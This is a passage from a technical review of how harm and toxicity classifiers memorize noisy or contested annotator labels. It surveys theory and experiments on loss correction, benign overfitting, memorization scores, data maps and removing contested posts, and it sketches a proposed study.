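| 2 | 24.1% | 67% | 100% |
| 3 | 4.4% | 100% | 100% |

In almost a quarter of datasets, correction turns a mixed answer into a completely wrong one. It still reduces the expected error from 35% to 28%, but this improvement is small compared with the near-certain repair of the insult. If the phrase appears only once, correction changes nothing. Liu also gives a general lower bound on the chance of failure, but for small odd numbers of posts this bound can exceed the exact binomial probabilities used here.

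Another method, peer loss, doesn't require knowing the error rate. For each training post, it takes the usual loss and subtracts the loss on a mismatched pair, which combines one randomly chosen post with the label of another. This penalizes predictions that only reflect how common each label is, and it pushes the model toward certainty. Liu shows that the push is very likely to be toward the true label for posts that appear many times. For rare posts, there is a substantial chance that it makes the classifier fully confident in the wrong label.

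Label smoothing mixes every label with a uniform one, for example by counting "harmful" as 90% harmful and 10% harmless. It does less harm than loss correction when most of a rare item's labels are wrong, but also less good when most are right.

The usual justification for loss correction is a proof that it recovers the true loss on average. Liu also points out that this proof assumes the model's answer is independent of the errors in the recorded labels. A model that has memorized those labels violates this assumption, so the guarantee may fail for the large networks where correction is needed.

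All of these results are about accuracy, and they assume memorization instead of measuring it, but they do suggest how unfairness could arise. Liu notes that rare items may come from historically disadvantaged groups, whose posts are scarce in the data, and that the standard repairs are least reliable for such items. *CARE* (2026) describes a related conflict between methods for noisy labels and methods for rare categories. The former tend to discard suspicious samples and lose information about rare categories, while the latter assume clean labels and may amplify the errors in them.

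### If the vote share is the truth

The example assumed that the phrase is harmless and that 40% of raters are mistaken. If that is right, more votes bring the recorded label closer to the truth, and Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025) work out in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* when a simple majority is the best possible way to find it. But suppose 60% of raters misread the phrase because they are outside the group. A three-rater majority is then wrong 64.8% of the time, and collecting more votes or more posts only makes the wrong label look more certain. Loss correction would require knowing that most labels are wrong, and Liu's analysis excludes that case by assuming that labels are positively related to the truth.

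Alternatively, nobody is mistaken, and the model should learn that 60% of people find the post harmful and 40% don't. The ranking of methods then changes. On the common insult, a model that memorizes the mix of labels outputs "harmful" about 65% of the time, close to the true share of 60%. Loss correction raises this to 100%, which would repair the label if the disagreement were annotator error but here removes real information about how people differ.

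How a classifier should treat a rare post with a single hard label depends on its purpose. If it must block or allow the post, the recorded majority may still be the best available guess, so Feldman's argument holds, but only by a small margin. If it must output a probability, fitting the hard label works poorly. When the true share is 60%, a model that outputs 100% or 0% based on one three-rater majority has an average squared distance of 0.23 from that share. Fitting the soft label from the same three votes gives 0.08, and always outputting 50% gives 0.01. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) also takes the annotators' distribution as the target, and treats its problem as distinct from learning with noisy labels.

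In *How many labelers do you have?*, Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) compare logistic regression trained on every individual vote with logistic regression trained on one majority label per item. With enough data, the model trained on individual votes recovers the probability that a single annotator will choose a label. The model trained on majority labels comes closer to the probability that most of the panel will choose it. If each annotator has a 60% chance of choosing a label, the probability that a majority will choose it is 64.8% with three annotators, 75% with eleven and 98% with 101. Adding annotators therefore makes the majority-trained model more overconfident about individual opinion, even though its labels become more reliable.

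This overconfidence can occur without memorization. The result holds as the number of training items grows without limit, when a logistic regression with a fixed number of parameters cannot store individual labels. A classifier that is too sure about contested posts may just be predicting the majority label correctly.

Training a classifier on all votes makes it more accurate than training on majority labels if the model of how annotators' answers vary is correct, and the advantage grows with the size of the panel. If that model is wrong, extra votes per item no longer help this method, while majority labels keep improving slowly as panels grow. Cheng and colleagues also assume that all annotators judge items along the same scale and differ only in how consistently they do so. This assumption fits disagreement caused by carelessness or doubt better than disagreement over values, in which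 two groups may rank the same posts in opposite orders.

*NUTMEG* (2025) describes a middle position between one truth and a single vote share. Its statistical model infers a separate label for each group of annotators while filtering out spam. In the example, it could record the phrase as harmless to the group that uses it and harmful to others. The classifier's owner would still have to decide whose label applies when the phrase appears in a new post.

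### From fitted noise to brittle decisions

A classifier can fit wrong labels and stay accurate on new data, which researchers call benign overfitting. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) showed in *How benign is benign overfitting?* that it may still become easy to fool. They measure adversarial error, the chance that the classifier misclassifies at least one input within a small distance of a new input.

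Suppose most data falls into a limited number of tight clusters, all the items in a cluster have the same true label, and some of the recorded labels are wrong at random. With enough data, nearly every cluster will contain at least one mislabelled training item. At an error rate of 5%, a cluster with 10 training items has a 40% chance of containing an error, and one with 100 items has a 99% chance. A classifier that fits every label must be wrong on the mislabelled item, and every other item in the cluster is close to it. The theorem holds for any kind of classifier, and ordinary accuracy may barely fall, because the classifier could be right everywhere except at the mislabelled points.

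In experiments on images, adversarial error grew with the share of wrong labels when networks fitted them all, as predicted. Networks trained to resist attacks left some of the wrong labels unfitted, but they also failed to fit unusual images that were correctly labelled. We would expect this trade-off from Feldman's argument, since a learner has trouble telling mislabelled images from unusual ones. Sanyal and colleagues add that removing label errors isn't enough to make a network robust, because standard training also favours simple decision boundaries that may run too close to the data.

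Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, dropped the requirement that clusters be dense and have a single true label. Take any bounded region that holds a share $\mu$ of the data, and let $N$ be the number of balls of radius $\rho/2$ needed to cover it. If labels are wrong independently at rate $\eta$, and the number of training items is at least

$$\frac{8N}{\mu\,\eta}\,\log\frac{2N}{\delta},$$

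then with probability $1-\delta$ every classifier that fits all the labels has an adversarial error of at least $\mu/4$ for changes of size $\rho$.

The theorem requires a number of training examples, $N$, that can grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions. For MNIST, a collection of small images of digits, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that $N$ would exceed $10^{784}$, although networks already show the effect with 50,000 training images. A better proof for arbitrary classifiers wouldn't close this gap, because some classifier can fit an exponentially large noisy dataset and remain robust, as a high-dimensional example they construct shows. Real networks' vulnerability must therefore come partly from how they generalize, for instance by extending a mislabelled point's influence too far around it.

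The location of the wrong labels also matters. If they occur only in rare subpopulations, a classifier can fit them all and remain almost robust, because few new inputs lie near them. Human mistakes seem to follow this pattern to some extent. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on photographs, using the majority label from three people. On CIFAR-10, where about 9% of these labels were wrong, the network was nearly as robust as one trained on clean labels, and clearly more robust than one trained with the same number of randomly placed errors.

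But contested posts can be common. If 60% of the population agrees on the label for each of ten similar posts containing a common insult, there is a 99% chance that the majority of three raters will differ from the population's view on at least one. The theory therefore gives most reason to worry about common kinds of post that divide raters, where memorization also improves accuracy least.

### Do text classifiers meet the conditions?

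The theorems require the classifier to fit every training label, which a fine-tuned language model can do but may not. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on reasoning problems such as sums, some with wrong answers. At first the models learned the general method and gave correct answers even to the wrongly labelled training problems. With more training, they also learned to reproduce nearly all the wrong answers. Many safety classifiers train for only a few passes over the data, so they may stop before this second stage. Harm may also lack a clear rule that a model could learn first, as it can with addition.

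The theorems also require errors to be independent. Errors are nearly independent when panels are chosen at random, but not when annotators share a misreading of the guidelines or when a fixed group does the labeling. The theorems also define error against one true label. If the vote share is the truth, neither label is simply wrong, though an operator may still object when two versions of the same post get opposite decisions.

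The condition on distance is the hardest to transfer from images to text. An attacker can change every pixel of an image by a tiny amount, but text changes in whole words, and a small step in a model's internal representation may not correspond to any sentence. The closest equivalent of a tight cluster in text is a set of paraphrases. Short, formulaic insults may form such clusters, but long and varied requests to a chatbot are less likely to.

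Newer theory doesn't yet fill these gaps. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, prove that a standard way of fitting noisy data exactly makes linear models vulnerable to adversarial attacks even when the true function is robust. Language models are transformers, which are far more complicated than linear models. Much of the research listed in *Understanding Generalization in Transformers* (2025) concerns transformers with one or two layers or with simplified, linear components. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) calls robustness guarantees for general transformers an open problem.

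Even where the conditions hold, the theorems show only that some nearby input is misclassified. In the proofs, that input is the mislabelled training item, so an equivalent attack on a text classifier would reword a post until it matched a training post with the wrong label. An ordinary paraphrase is unlikely to do that. Memorized labels would cause frequent label flips only if the classifier applied each one to many similar wordings, which is the same coupling that makes a memorized label useful on a rare post.

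## Experiments that measure memorization of human labels

Most direct measurements of memorization use photographs, where people usually agree on the right label once they look carefully. These measurements show what networks do with labels that hurried annotators got wrong, and they are the closest available evidence on posts that annotators disagree about.

### Estimating the score

Feldman and Zhang estimate each item's memorization score by comparing the models whose random 70% of the data included the item with the models that missed it. With 4,000 models, about 2,800 train on any given post and 1,200 don't. If 2,660 of the first group and 480 of the second give the recorded label, the inclusion probability is 0.95, the exclusion probability is 0.40 and the score is 0.55. Feldman and Zhang prove that, apart from a term that is negligible here, the expected squared error of the estimate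 is at most

$$\frac{1}{pt} + \frac{1}{(1-p)t},$$

where $t$ is the number of models and $p$ is the smaller of the two shares, items included and items left out. For 4,000 models and 70% subsets, the typical error is at most 0.035. Larger subsets would bring the estimate closer to the score for the full dataset, but fewer models would then have missed any given item.

Feldman and Zhang tried a shortcut for measuring memorization that was 720 times faster than full retraining, but it failed. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, then kept its internal features fixed and retrained only the last layer on each subset of the images. Only 38 images had a memorization score of 0.25 or more, compared with 18,099 under full retraining. The original network had already trained on every label, so the images left out of each subset had still helped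 shape its features.

With full retraining, about 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6. The high-scoring images were a mix of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled images. On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang also found 888 test images whose accuracy depended heavily on particular memorized training images, usually just one. Without those training images, accuracy on the 888 fell from 72% to 45%, which accounted for nearly all of the drop in overall accuracy. The long-tail theory predicts such pairs of training and test images, although the strongest pairs were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series.

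These datasets have one label per image, so the results don't show whether people would have disagreed about the memorized images.

### Clean patterns first, wrong labels later

How much a network memorizes also depends on when training stops. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, trained an image network on CIFAR-10 after changing 40% of the labels at random. Early in training, the network predicted the true label for many of the mislabeled images, but it later reproduced the wrong labels.

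They prove that a simple linear classifier goes through the same two stages. Each training item influences the classifier in proportion to the gap between the item's recorded label and the classifier's current probability. The gaps are similar at the start, so the correctly labelled majority determines the direction of the early updates. Once the classifier fits that majority, the majority's influence shrinks, while the influence of the mislabelled items grows until it dominates. The proof assumes nearly as many input dimensions as training items, which lets the classifier fit every wrong label.

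Text classifiers can memorize random harm labels too. In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, Dankers and Titov (2024) randomly changed 15% of the labels in 12 text datasets, including two of hate speech. They then trained four small language models on each dataset for 50 passes over the data. Training accuracy came close to 100%. The models could not have inferred the changed labels from other examples, so they must have memorized them. This memorization was spread across the network, since changing any one of the 12 layers usually undid less than 15% of it.

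Fifty epochs is a lot for a safety classifier, but a short training run may still memorize the labels, even with a large dataset. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) found that a network can need fewer passes over a larger dataset to memorize all of it, even when the images and labels share no structure.

All three experiments used artificial labels, whereas people tend to make the same mistakes about the same kinds of item.

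### Human errors on photographs

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) collected three labels from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, which are only 32 pixels wide. About 18% of the individual labels differed from the dataset's original labels, which they treated as the truth.

Nearly every wrong label in the resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, belongs to one of the images the three workers disagreed on, which makes the dataset more relevant to contested items than you would expect from its error rate. All three workers were right on 59.8% of the images and all three agreed on 60.3%, so they agreed on a wrong label for only about 0.5%.

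For comparison, Wei and colleagues made synthetic errors with the same rates of confusion between classes. If workers had labeled a certain share of deer "horse", the team gave that label to the same share of deer, chosen at random. A standard network trained on one human label per image reached 85.0% test accuracy, 6 points lower than with synthetic errors. The human errors were concentrated in particular kinds of image. When the team divided each class into five clusters of similar images, the pattern of errors varied between clusters far more than chance would allow. On CIFAR-100, which has more classes, the gap in accuracy was only 1.2 points.

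Wei and colleagues also report that networks memorize human labels more easily than synthetic ones, but they count an image as memorized if the network gives any label a probability above 0.95. This measures confidence, so it would include labels that the network had learned from other images.

Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, estimated the memorization score itself. They used one human label per image and built a held-out set with equal numbers of wrong and correct labels. They trained 1,500 networks, leaving out a random 30% of this set each time, so about 1,050 networks trained on each label in the set and about 450 did not. They repeated the procedure with synthetic errors.

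They expected the human errors to have lower scores, because a network might learn them as a pattern. The raw scores seemed to show the opposite: low scores were more common among the synthetic errors. The two probabilities explain why:

| | Inclusion probability | Exclusion probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| More common among human errors | High | High | Low |
| More common among synthetic errors | Low | Low | Low |

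Many synthetic errors had low scores because the networks did not learn them even when trained on them. Human errors had both probabilities above 0.6 more often than synthetic errors did. For these human errors, most networks that had never seen the image still gave it the wrong label, because they had learned the error from other images.

These learned errors formed tight groups of similar images that shared a wrong label, usually the label of the most similar class. For example, images in one group of deer often had the label "horse". Some of the animals look like moose, so perhaps none of the ten classes fits them well.

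Lim and colleagues judged both the difference in density and the groups from plots, and they don't report what share of human errors the networks learned this way. They also compared wrong labels with correct ones without considering whether the workers agreed, so a correct label on an image that divided the workers counts the same as one on an easy image. Since CIFAR-10N includes all three votes, researchers could repeat the analysis with contested and unanimous images separated.

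Learned errors can lower a model's accuracy. In a further experiment, Lim and colleagues created clusters of errors by choosing random points among the images and giving all nearby images the label of the closest other class. With 35% of labels wrong, a standard network reached 75.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.4% when the errors lay along the boundaries between classes. The experiment measured only accuracy, but it suggests that wrong labels do more damage when similar items share them.

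### When annotators share a view

If most annotators mistake an in-group phrase for an insult, a classifier could learn their misreading as a rule. The labels will then have memorization scores close to zero, so filtering out memorized labels would leave the bias in place.

The score also depends on how each panel happened to vote. If 70% of possible annotators consider the phrase offensive, random panels of three will record "offensive" on 78% of the posts. A classifier trained on many of these posts will probably answer "offensive" for new ones. The labels on that 78% score near zero, although many of the posts are contested. The classifier has to memorize the other 22% or leave them unlearned. Two posts that divide people equally can therefore have opposite scores, and an average over all contested posts would hide the difference.

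In this example, the labels that require memorization are the ones that match the minority's view. Stopping training early or otherwise limiting memorization would remove that view from the classifier's answers first. Feldman and Zhang similarly warn that limiting memorization will reduce accuracy most for groups with few examples in the data.

### Influence scores for text

Retraining thousands of language models is expensive, so researchers who work with text usually estimate the effect of leaving an item out. In *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, Xiaosen Zheng and Jing Jiang calculate from a single trained model how much the probability of an item's recorded label would fall if the item had slightly less weight in training. This quantity, called self-influence, is

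$$-\nabla_\theta P(y \mid x)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(x,y),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $L$ is the loss on the item and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The right-hand gradient describes how the item pulls on the parameters, and the left-hand one how the parameters affect the probability of its label. The matrix between them accounts for how firmly the training data as a whole hold the parameters in place. The result approximates the difference between the inclusion and exclusion probabilities without giving either one.

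Zheng and Jiang applied this to film reviews, sentence pairs, and questions sorted by topic, using a compact version of BERT. The most memorized reviews were atypical. In the 10% of negative reviews with the highest memorization scores, an average of 36% of phrases were positive, compared with 23% for all negative reviews and 15% for the 10% with the lowest scores. Removing the 30% of reviews with the highest scores lowered test accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 points for removing a random 30%.

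They also traced each score to individual words. The words that contributed most tended to suggest a different label, such as "tremendous promise" in a negative review. By analogy, a safety classifier might have to memorize the label "normal" for a post that quotes a slur to condemn it, if the data contain few such posts. But none of their three datasets is about harm, and they didn't look at annotators' votes.

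One dataset in *Make Every Example Count* (Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova, 2023) consists of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, each with a single label, toxic or not toxic. Removing the 5% of comments with the highest self-influence raised test accuracy from 92.6% to 93.2%. Zheng and Jiang had found that removing high-scoring reviews lowered accuracy. Perhaps more of the high-scoring comments had bad labels, but the gain is small, and it is the best result from several ways of computing the scores. Bejan and colleagues also used an algorithm to select comments during training based on their scores. It drew heavily on the highest-scoring comments throughout and raised another model's accuracy from 91.7% to 93.6%, so those comments probably weren't all harmful to train on.

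For a dataset of questions and answers, the team could check the self-influence scores against 205 items that experts had reviewed. No item with a wrong label was among the 20% with the highest self-influence. But when the team shuffled the labels of 10% of the data, 94% of these artificial errors were in the top 30%. This fits Lim and colleagues' finding that human and random errors behave differently. The scores don't show, however, whether the model learned the human errors from similar items or didn't learn them at all.

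### Rare or mislabelled?

In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) propose a way to tell rare items from mislabelled ones, since both can have high memorization scores. They split the training data in half and train a network on the first half until it fits every label. They then continue training on only the second half and note when the network stops giving each first-half item its recorded label.

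The network forgets mislabelled items quickly, because the second half contains many similar items with the right label, and forgets rare items slowly, because the second half contains few items like them. On CIFAR-10 with 10% of labels changed at random, this method ranked a mislabelled image ahead of a correctly labelled one 94% of the time, compared with 74% when images were ranked by how late the network first learned them. Ranking by the network's average confidence in the recorded label during training achieved 95%, but Maini and colleagues argue that measures from a single round of training tend not to distinguish rare items from mislabelled ones.

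They also tried the method on film reviews with BERT. One of the first sentences BERT forgot was "Lacks depth", which was wrongly labeled positive. They may have introduced some of these labeling errors themselves.

Contested posts would be harder to sort. For the phrase that 70% of annotators find offensive, about 78% of similar posts in the second half have the label "offensive". The network would quickly forget a "not offensive" label from the first half, and the method would flag an honest minority view as a mistake. If every panel shared the same misreading, no labels in the second half would contradict it, so training on them would not make the network forget it. The network would also be slow to forget a wrong label on a rare phrase, which would make the error look like a useful rare example.

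### An experiment on contested harm labels

No published study seems to have compared memorization scores or self-influence for harm labels with annotators' individual votes, but the data for such a study exist. *Towards non-toxic landscapes* (2019) describes one such dataset, *Wikipedia Detox*, in which about ten annotators rated the toxicity of each of the 160,000 comments from discussion pages.

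Ten votes per comment are enough to distinguish annotators' overall opinion from the chance result of a small panel. For each comment, a researcher could draw three votes at random, use their majority as the training label, and estimate disagreement from the rest. The researcher would then choose a few thousand comments with different levels of disagreement, including some whose training label matches the majority of the remaining votes and some whose label doesn't. Unanimous comments of similar length and subject would serve as a comparison.

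The researcher would then train 1,500 classifiers, leaving out a random 30% of the chosen comments each time, as Lim and colleagues did. The standard error of each comment's score would be at most 0.03. The researcher would also save every classifier after each epoch to see when memorization begins. Each run should retrain all the layers that normally learn from harm labels, because fixed features from a classifier that had seen every label would spoil the comparison, as they did in Feldman and Zhang's shortcut.

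Because of the accuracy ceiling for random panels, classifiers that fit every label must have an average memorization score of at least 0.22 on comments that 70% of annotators would call toxic. A much higher average would mean that the classifiers predict even the majority view poorly from similar comments. A lower average would mean that they leave some labels unlearned, which would also show in the inclusion probabilities. Repeating the experiment with new panels would show how much of a comment's score comes from its text and how much from the three votes.

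To find out whether classifiers learn shared views as rules, the researcher would also need to know who gave each vote, and could then compare random panels with panels of like-minded annotators. If the views are consistent, the like-minded panels should produce higher exclusion probabilities and lower memorization scores, even though opinion in the whole population is just as divided.

HateXplain would be a useful second dataset because it shows which labels annotators were divided between. Muhumuza and colleagues found that 43% of the contested test posts were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive". An operator who blocks both would treat these posts the same way under either label, so experiments should report scores on them separately from scores on posts that some annotators called normal.

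The computing time depends mostly on the size of the classifier. If one training run on HateXplain takes ten minutes, 1,500 runs take 250 hours on a single processor. Guard models with billions of parameters would take far longer, so researchers might have to rely on results from smaller models. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) found that memorization in a language model with 12 billion parameters could be predicted from memorization in one with 410 million, but it measured memorization of training text, not labels.

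The researcher could also use the same classifiers to test whether memorization makes decisions brittle. The researcher would reword each chosen comment without changing its meaning and count how often each classifier changes its label. Because the classifiers that train on a comment are chosen at random, any systematic difference in label changes between them and the other classifiers must come from training on that comment. If memorized labels make decisions brittle, the classifiers that trained on the comment should change their labels more often.

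## Training records: how classifiers learn contested posts

Researchers can track how a classifier learns each post during a single training run, using a tiny fraction of the compute that 1,500 runs would take. After every epoch, they note the probability that the classifier gives to the post's recorded label. Several teams have compared these training records with annotators' votes on toxic posts. But the classifier trains on all of these posts, so the records contain no exclusion probabilities and can't establish memorization by themselves.

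### Confidence and variability

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, reduced each record to two numbers. If $p_e$ is the probability of the recorded label after epoch $e$, and training lasts $E$ epochs, then confidence $\mu$ is the average probability and variability $\sigma$ is its standard deviation:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(p_e-\mu)^2}.$$

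Here are two invented posts:

| | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Post B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.27 |

For post B, the average squared distance from 0.44 is 0.074, and its square root is 0.27.

Confidence in this sense always refers to the recorded label. A classifier that gives "harmless" a probability of 0.95 when the recorded label is "harmful" has a confidence of only 0.05 on the data map. An overconfident classifier can therefore have low confidence on the map, which does not measure calibration.

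A data map plots every training item by these two numbers. Items with high confidence and low variability, like post A, are easy to learn. Items with low confidence and low variability are hard to learn, because the classifier rarely gives the recorded label. Swayamdipta and colleagues call items with high variability, like post B, ambiguous. These lie mostly in the middle of the confidence range because the variability of numbers between 0 and 1 with mean $\mu$ can't exceed $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, which is 0.5 at a confidence of 0.5 but only 0.27 at 0.92.

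"Ambiguous" describes how the classifier's answers changed during training, not what people thought of the text. A classifier may learn a post late even though all annotators agreed on it, perhaps because the post uses unusual words. A post that divided annotators can still be easy for a classifier that relies on keywords. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, found that 50 potentially offensive words carried most of the information BERT could use in one hate speech dataset. If a post contains such a word and its recorded label is "hateful", BERT will probably learn the label quickly, even if only two of three annotators chose that label.

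Swayamdipta and colleagues compared their map with the votes of five annotators on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators mostly agreed on items with high confidence and often disagreed on those with low confidence. Variability added little information about agreement once confidence was known.

*SQuARe* (2023), a dataset of sensitive questions and possible replies, reports that the replies that were ambiguous for a classifier were often the ones annotators disagreed about. Both this and the earlier finding can be true, because variability tends to rise as confidence falls from near 1 toward the middle. To get examples that were difficult only for the classifier, *SQuARe* used ambiguous replies on which all annotators agreed.

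### Mistakes and valid disagreement

Low confidence can also point to wrong labels. Swayamdipta and colleagues changed 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a dataset of commonsense puzzles, and retrained the model. Its confidence in the changed labels dropped so far that a simple rule using only confidence perfectly separated them from a sample of unchanged labels. They applied the rule to the original labels and checked 100 items by hand. Of the items the rule flagged, 67% were mislabelled or too ambiguous to settle, compared with 13% of the others.

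"Mislabelled or ambiguous" combines two kinds of example that need to be kept apart for contested posts. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested whether a data map can separate them. Four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs and explained every label. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it now rejected their own explanation, which happened for 129 of 878 labels.

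Ranking the labels from lowest to highest confidence found label errors only slightly better than a random order did. The confidence ranking had an average precision, which rewards placing errors near the top, of 22.8, compared with 14.7 for the random order. Ranking the labels by how often the other annotators accepted the explanations scored 46.5. Among the hundred labels with the lowest confidence, about 24 were errors, and roughly half were valid labels on items with more than one valid answer. Deleting low-confidence labels to clean a dataset may therefore remove more valid disagreement than error.

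Confidence was more useful when combined with the votes. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked labels by how many annotators had chosen them and used confidence only to break ties, average precision rose to 50.4. The items were not about harm, and annotators' values may matter more in judgments about harm.

### Agreement and confidence on toxic posts

Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, made data maps for three datasets of social media posts: the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), the Multi-Domain Agreement dataset of tweets, and Measuring Hate Speech, a collection of comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter. SBIC contains about 45,000 posts from Reddit, Twitter, hate sites and similar sources. Its annotators answered questions about each post, such as whether it was offensive, which group it targeted and what it implied. Anand and colleagues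 used their answers about whether the writer intended to offend.

They trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, for five epochs with one label per post. They then correlated its confidence with annotator agreement, the share of annotators who chose the majority label:

| Dataset | Possible labels | Average votes per post | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Domain Agreement | 2 | 5 | 0.44 |
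| SBIC | 2 | 3.2 | 0.37 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 3 | 2.3 | 0.45 |

RoBERTa was less confident on contested posts in all three datasets, though annotator agreement accounts for only 14% to 20% of the variance in confidence. The real relationship is probably somewhat stronger, because two or three votes are a poor measure of how divided people are. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) made a similar comparison on photographs and found correlations between 0.24 and 0.55.

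A classifier that has memorized nothing would show the same pattern. Suppose 60% of people would call each of many similar posts offensive, so that random panels of three record "offensive" on 64.8% of them. A well-calibrated classifier gives every such post a 0.648 probability of being labelled "offensive". Its average confidence in the recorded labels is then

$$0.648^2 + 0.352^2 = 0.54.$$

For posts with 90% support, the same calculation gives 0.95. Memorization would narrow this gap, because a classifier that stored every label would end up close to 1 on both kinds of post. So the correlations are no evidence that RoBERTa memorized contested labels, and if anything they suggest it hadn't yet fitted many of them.

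### A model that learns individual votes

Anand and colleagues argue that contested posts look hard to learn because a model trained on majority labels never receives the minority votes. To test this, they trained DisCo, a model that predicts an annotator's label from the post and the annotator's identity. Overall, DisCo was more confident in majority votes than in minority votes. But on posts where RoBERTa's confidence in the majority label was below 0.5, DisCo was more confident in the minority votes. They conclude that DisCo extracted valuable information from votes that majority labeling discards.

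The way these posts were chosen could produce much of that reversal. With two possible labels, if RoBERTa's average confidence in the majority label is 0.3, its average probability for the minority label is 0.7. RoBERTa therefore already favoured the minority label on every one of these posts, although it had never trained on a minority vote, presumably because similar posts had that label. DisCo learned from the same posts and would probably favour the minority label too, even if it ignored who the annotators were.

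A simple control would be to train RoBERTa again on the same majority labels but with different starting weights. If the second RoBERTa favoured the minority label on these posts as strongly as DisCo did, the reversal would not be evidence that the individual votes helped. Anand and colleagues don't report such a control.

This objection applies to SBIC and Multi-Domain Agreement but not directly to Measuring Hate Speech, which has three labels. With three labels, a confidence below 0.5 doesn't mean that RoBERTa gave either of the other labels a higher probability. A statistical model combines the annotators' answers to ten questions into a score, and cut-offs turn the score into the recorded label, so the label isn't a majority vote. Some of the labels look plainly wrong. One comment that uses a homophobic slur and tells its target to burn in hell is labeled "supportive". Learning from the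 individual annotators could well help with posts like that.

Another result is better evidence that DisCo distinguishes between annotators. On some contested posts in the two-label datasets, it gave a probability above 0.5 to "offensive" for one annotator and to "not offensive" for another. A model can't do this without using information about the annotator. But DisCo had trained on these votes, so it may have memorized them individually or learned each annotator's habits. Predictions for votes left out of training would help show which it did.

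*Multi-Modal Personalized Hate Speech Analysis using Differential Dataset Cartography* (Kocoń, Baran and Kanclerz, 2023) compares two models by subtracting one's training records from the other's. The resulting differential data map shows how much each item's confidence, variability and correctness (the share of epochs in which the model gives the recorded label) change between the models. The team used the Measuring Hate Speech dataset to compare an ordinary RoBERTa with three versions that also received the annotator's identity.

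The best of these, HuBi-Medium, raised the F1 score for hate speech from 52.9 to 59.9 on ratings left out of training. Variability fell for most items. But it also had the largest groups of items whose correctness dropped sharply, so its final result was better even though it gave more wrong answers on those items during training. Its confidence mostly rose for annotators who gave similar ratings throughout and fell most for those whose ratings varied. A model can quickly learn that an annotator nearly always answers "not hateful", so higher confidence doesn't necessarily mean it has learned which comments that person finds hateful.

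### Removing contested posts by region

Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Offensive Language Dataset Insights from Training Dynamics and Human Agreement Level*, used data maps to decide which contested posts to delete. Their method, CONELA, sorts posts into easy, ambiguous and hard regions, then removes the easy and hard posts on which annotators disagreed. It keeps all ambiguous posts. They reason that contested posts in the easy region make a classifier overconfident in misleading patterns and that many in the hard region are mislabelled.

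CONELA removed 20% of SBIC's training posts, 7% of those in OLID, a dataset of offensive tweets, and 29% of those in ETHOS, a set of only 798 YouTube and Reddit comments. The team trained BERT on each dataset before and after the removal and tested it on all three. They also tested it on DynaHate, which people and models built together over several rounds, and on ToxiGen, which consists of machine-generated text. These are the F1 scores:

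| Tested on | Trained on SBIC | Trained on OLID | Trained on ETHOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | 85.52 → 87.56 | 58.97 → 61.49 | 58.93 → 66.59 |
| OLID | 83.64 → 90.35 | 97.21 → 97.28 | 59.51 → 72.39 |
| ETHOS | 72.47 → 76.59 | 60.07 → 61.06 | 68.56 → 71.99 |
| DynaHate | 72.21 → 73.47 | 53.51 → 55.57 | 58.47 → 61.31 |
| ToxiGen | 61.67 → 64.08 | 38.82 → 39.63 | 40.06 → 48.22 |

All 15 scores rose, some by much more than the variation between repeated runs. The gain from SBIC to OLID, for example, is 6.7 points, with standard deviations of about 1. The results for ETHOS are less certain because its test set has only 100 comments and the standard deviations reach 7 points.

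Kim and colleagues also removed different groups of contested posts from SBIC and averaged the scores over the five test sets. The average was 75.10 with all the training data and 75.13 without the easy contested posts, which gives little support to the idea that these posts mislead the classifier. Removing only the hard ones raised it to 77.63, and removing both raised it to 78.41. They report 77.41 for removing every contested post, but that figure may be an error, since all five scores behind it are exactly 1.00 below CONELA's, and separate training runs would hardly ever produce such a constant difference.

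None of these comparisons includes a control in which the same number of posts is removed at random. Having fewer posts probably doesn't explain the gains by itself, since Swayamdipta and colleagues found that training on a random third of WinoGrande lowered accuracy from 79.7% to 73.3%. But the removal may have changed the balance between offensive and harmless posts, which can affect F1. A more useful control would remove hard posts with unanimous labels. If that helped just as much, the benefit would come from removing posts the classifier struggles with, whether or not annotators disagreed about them.

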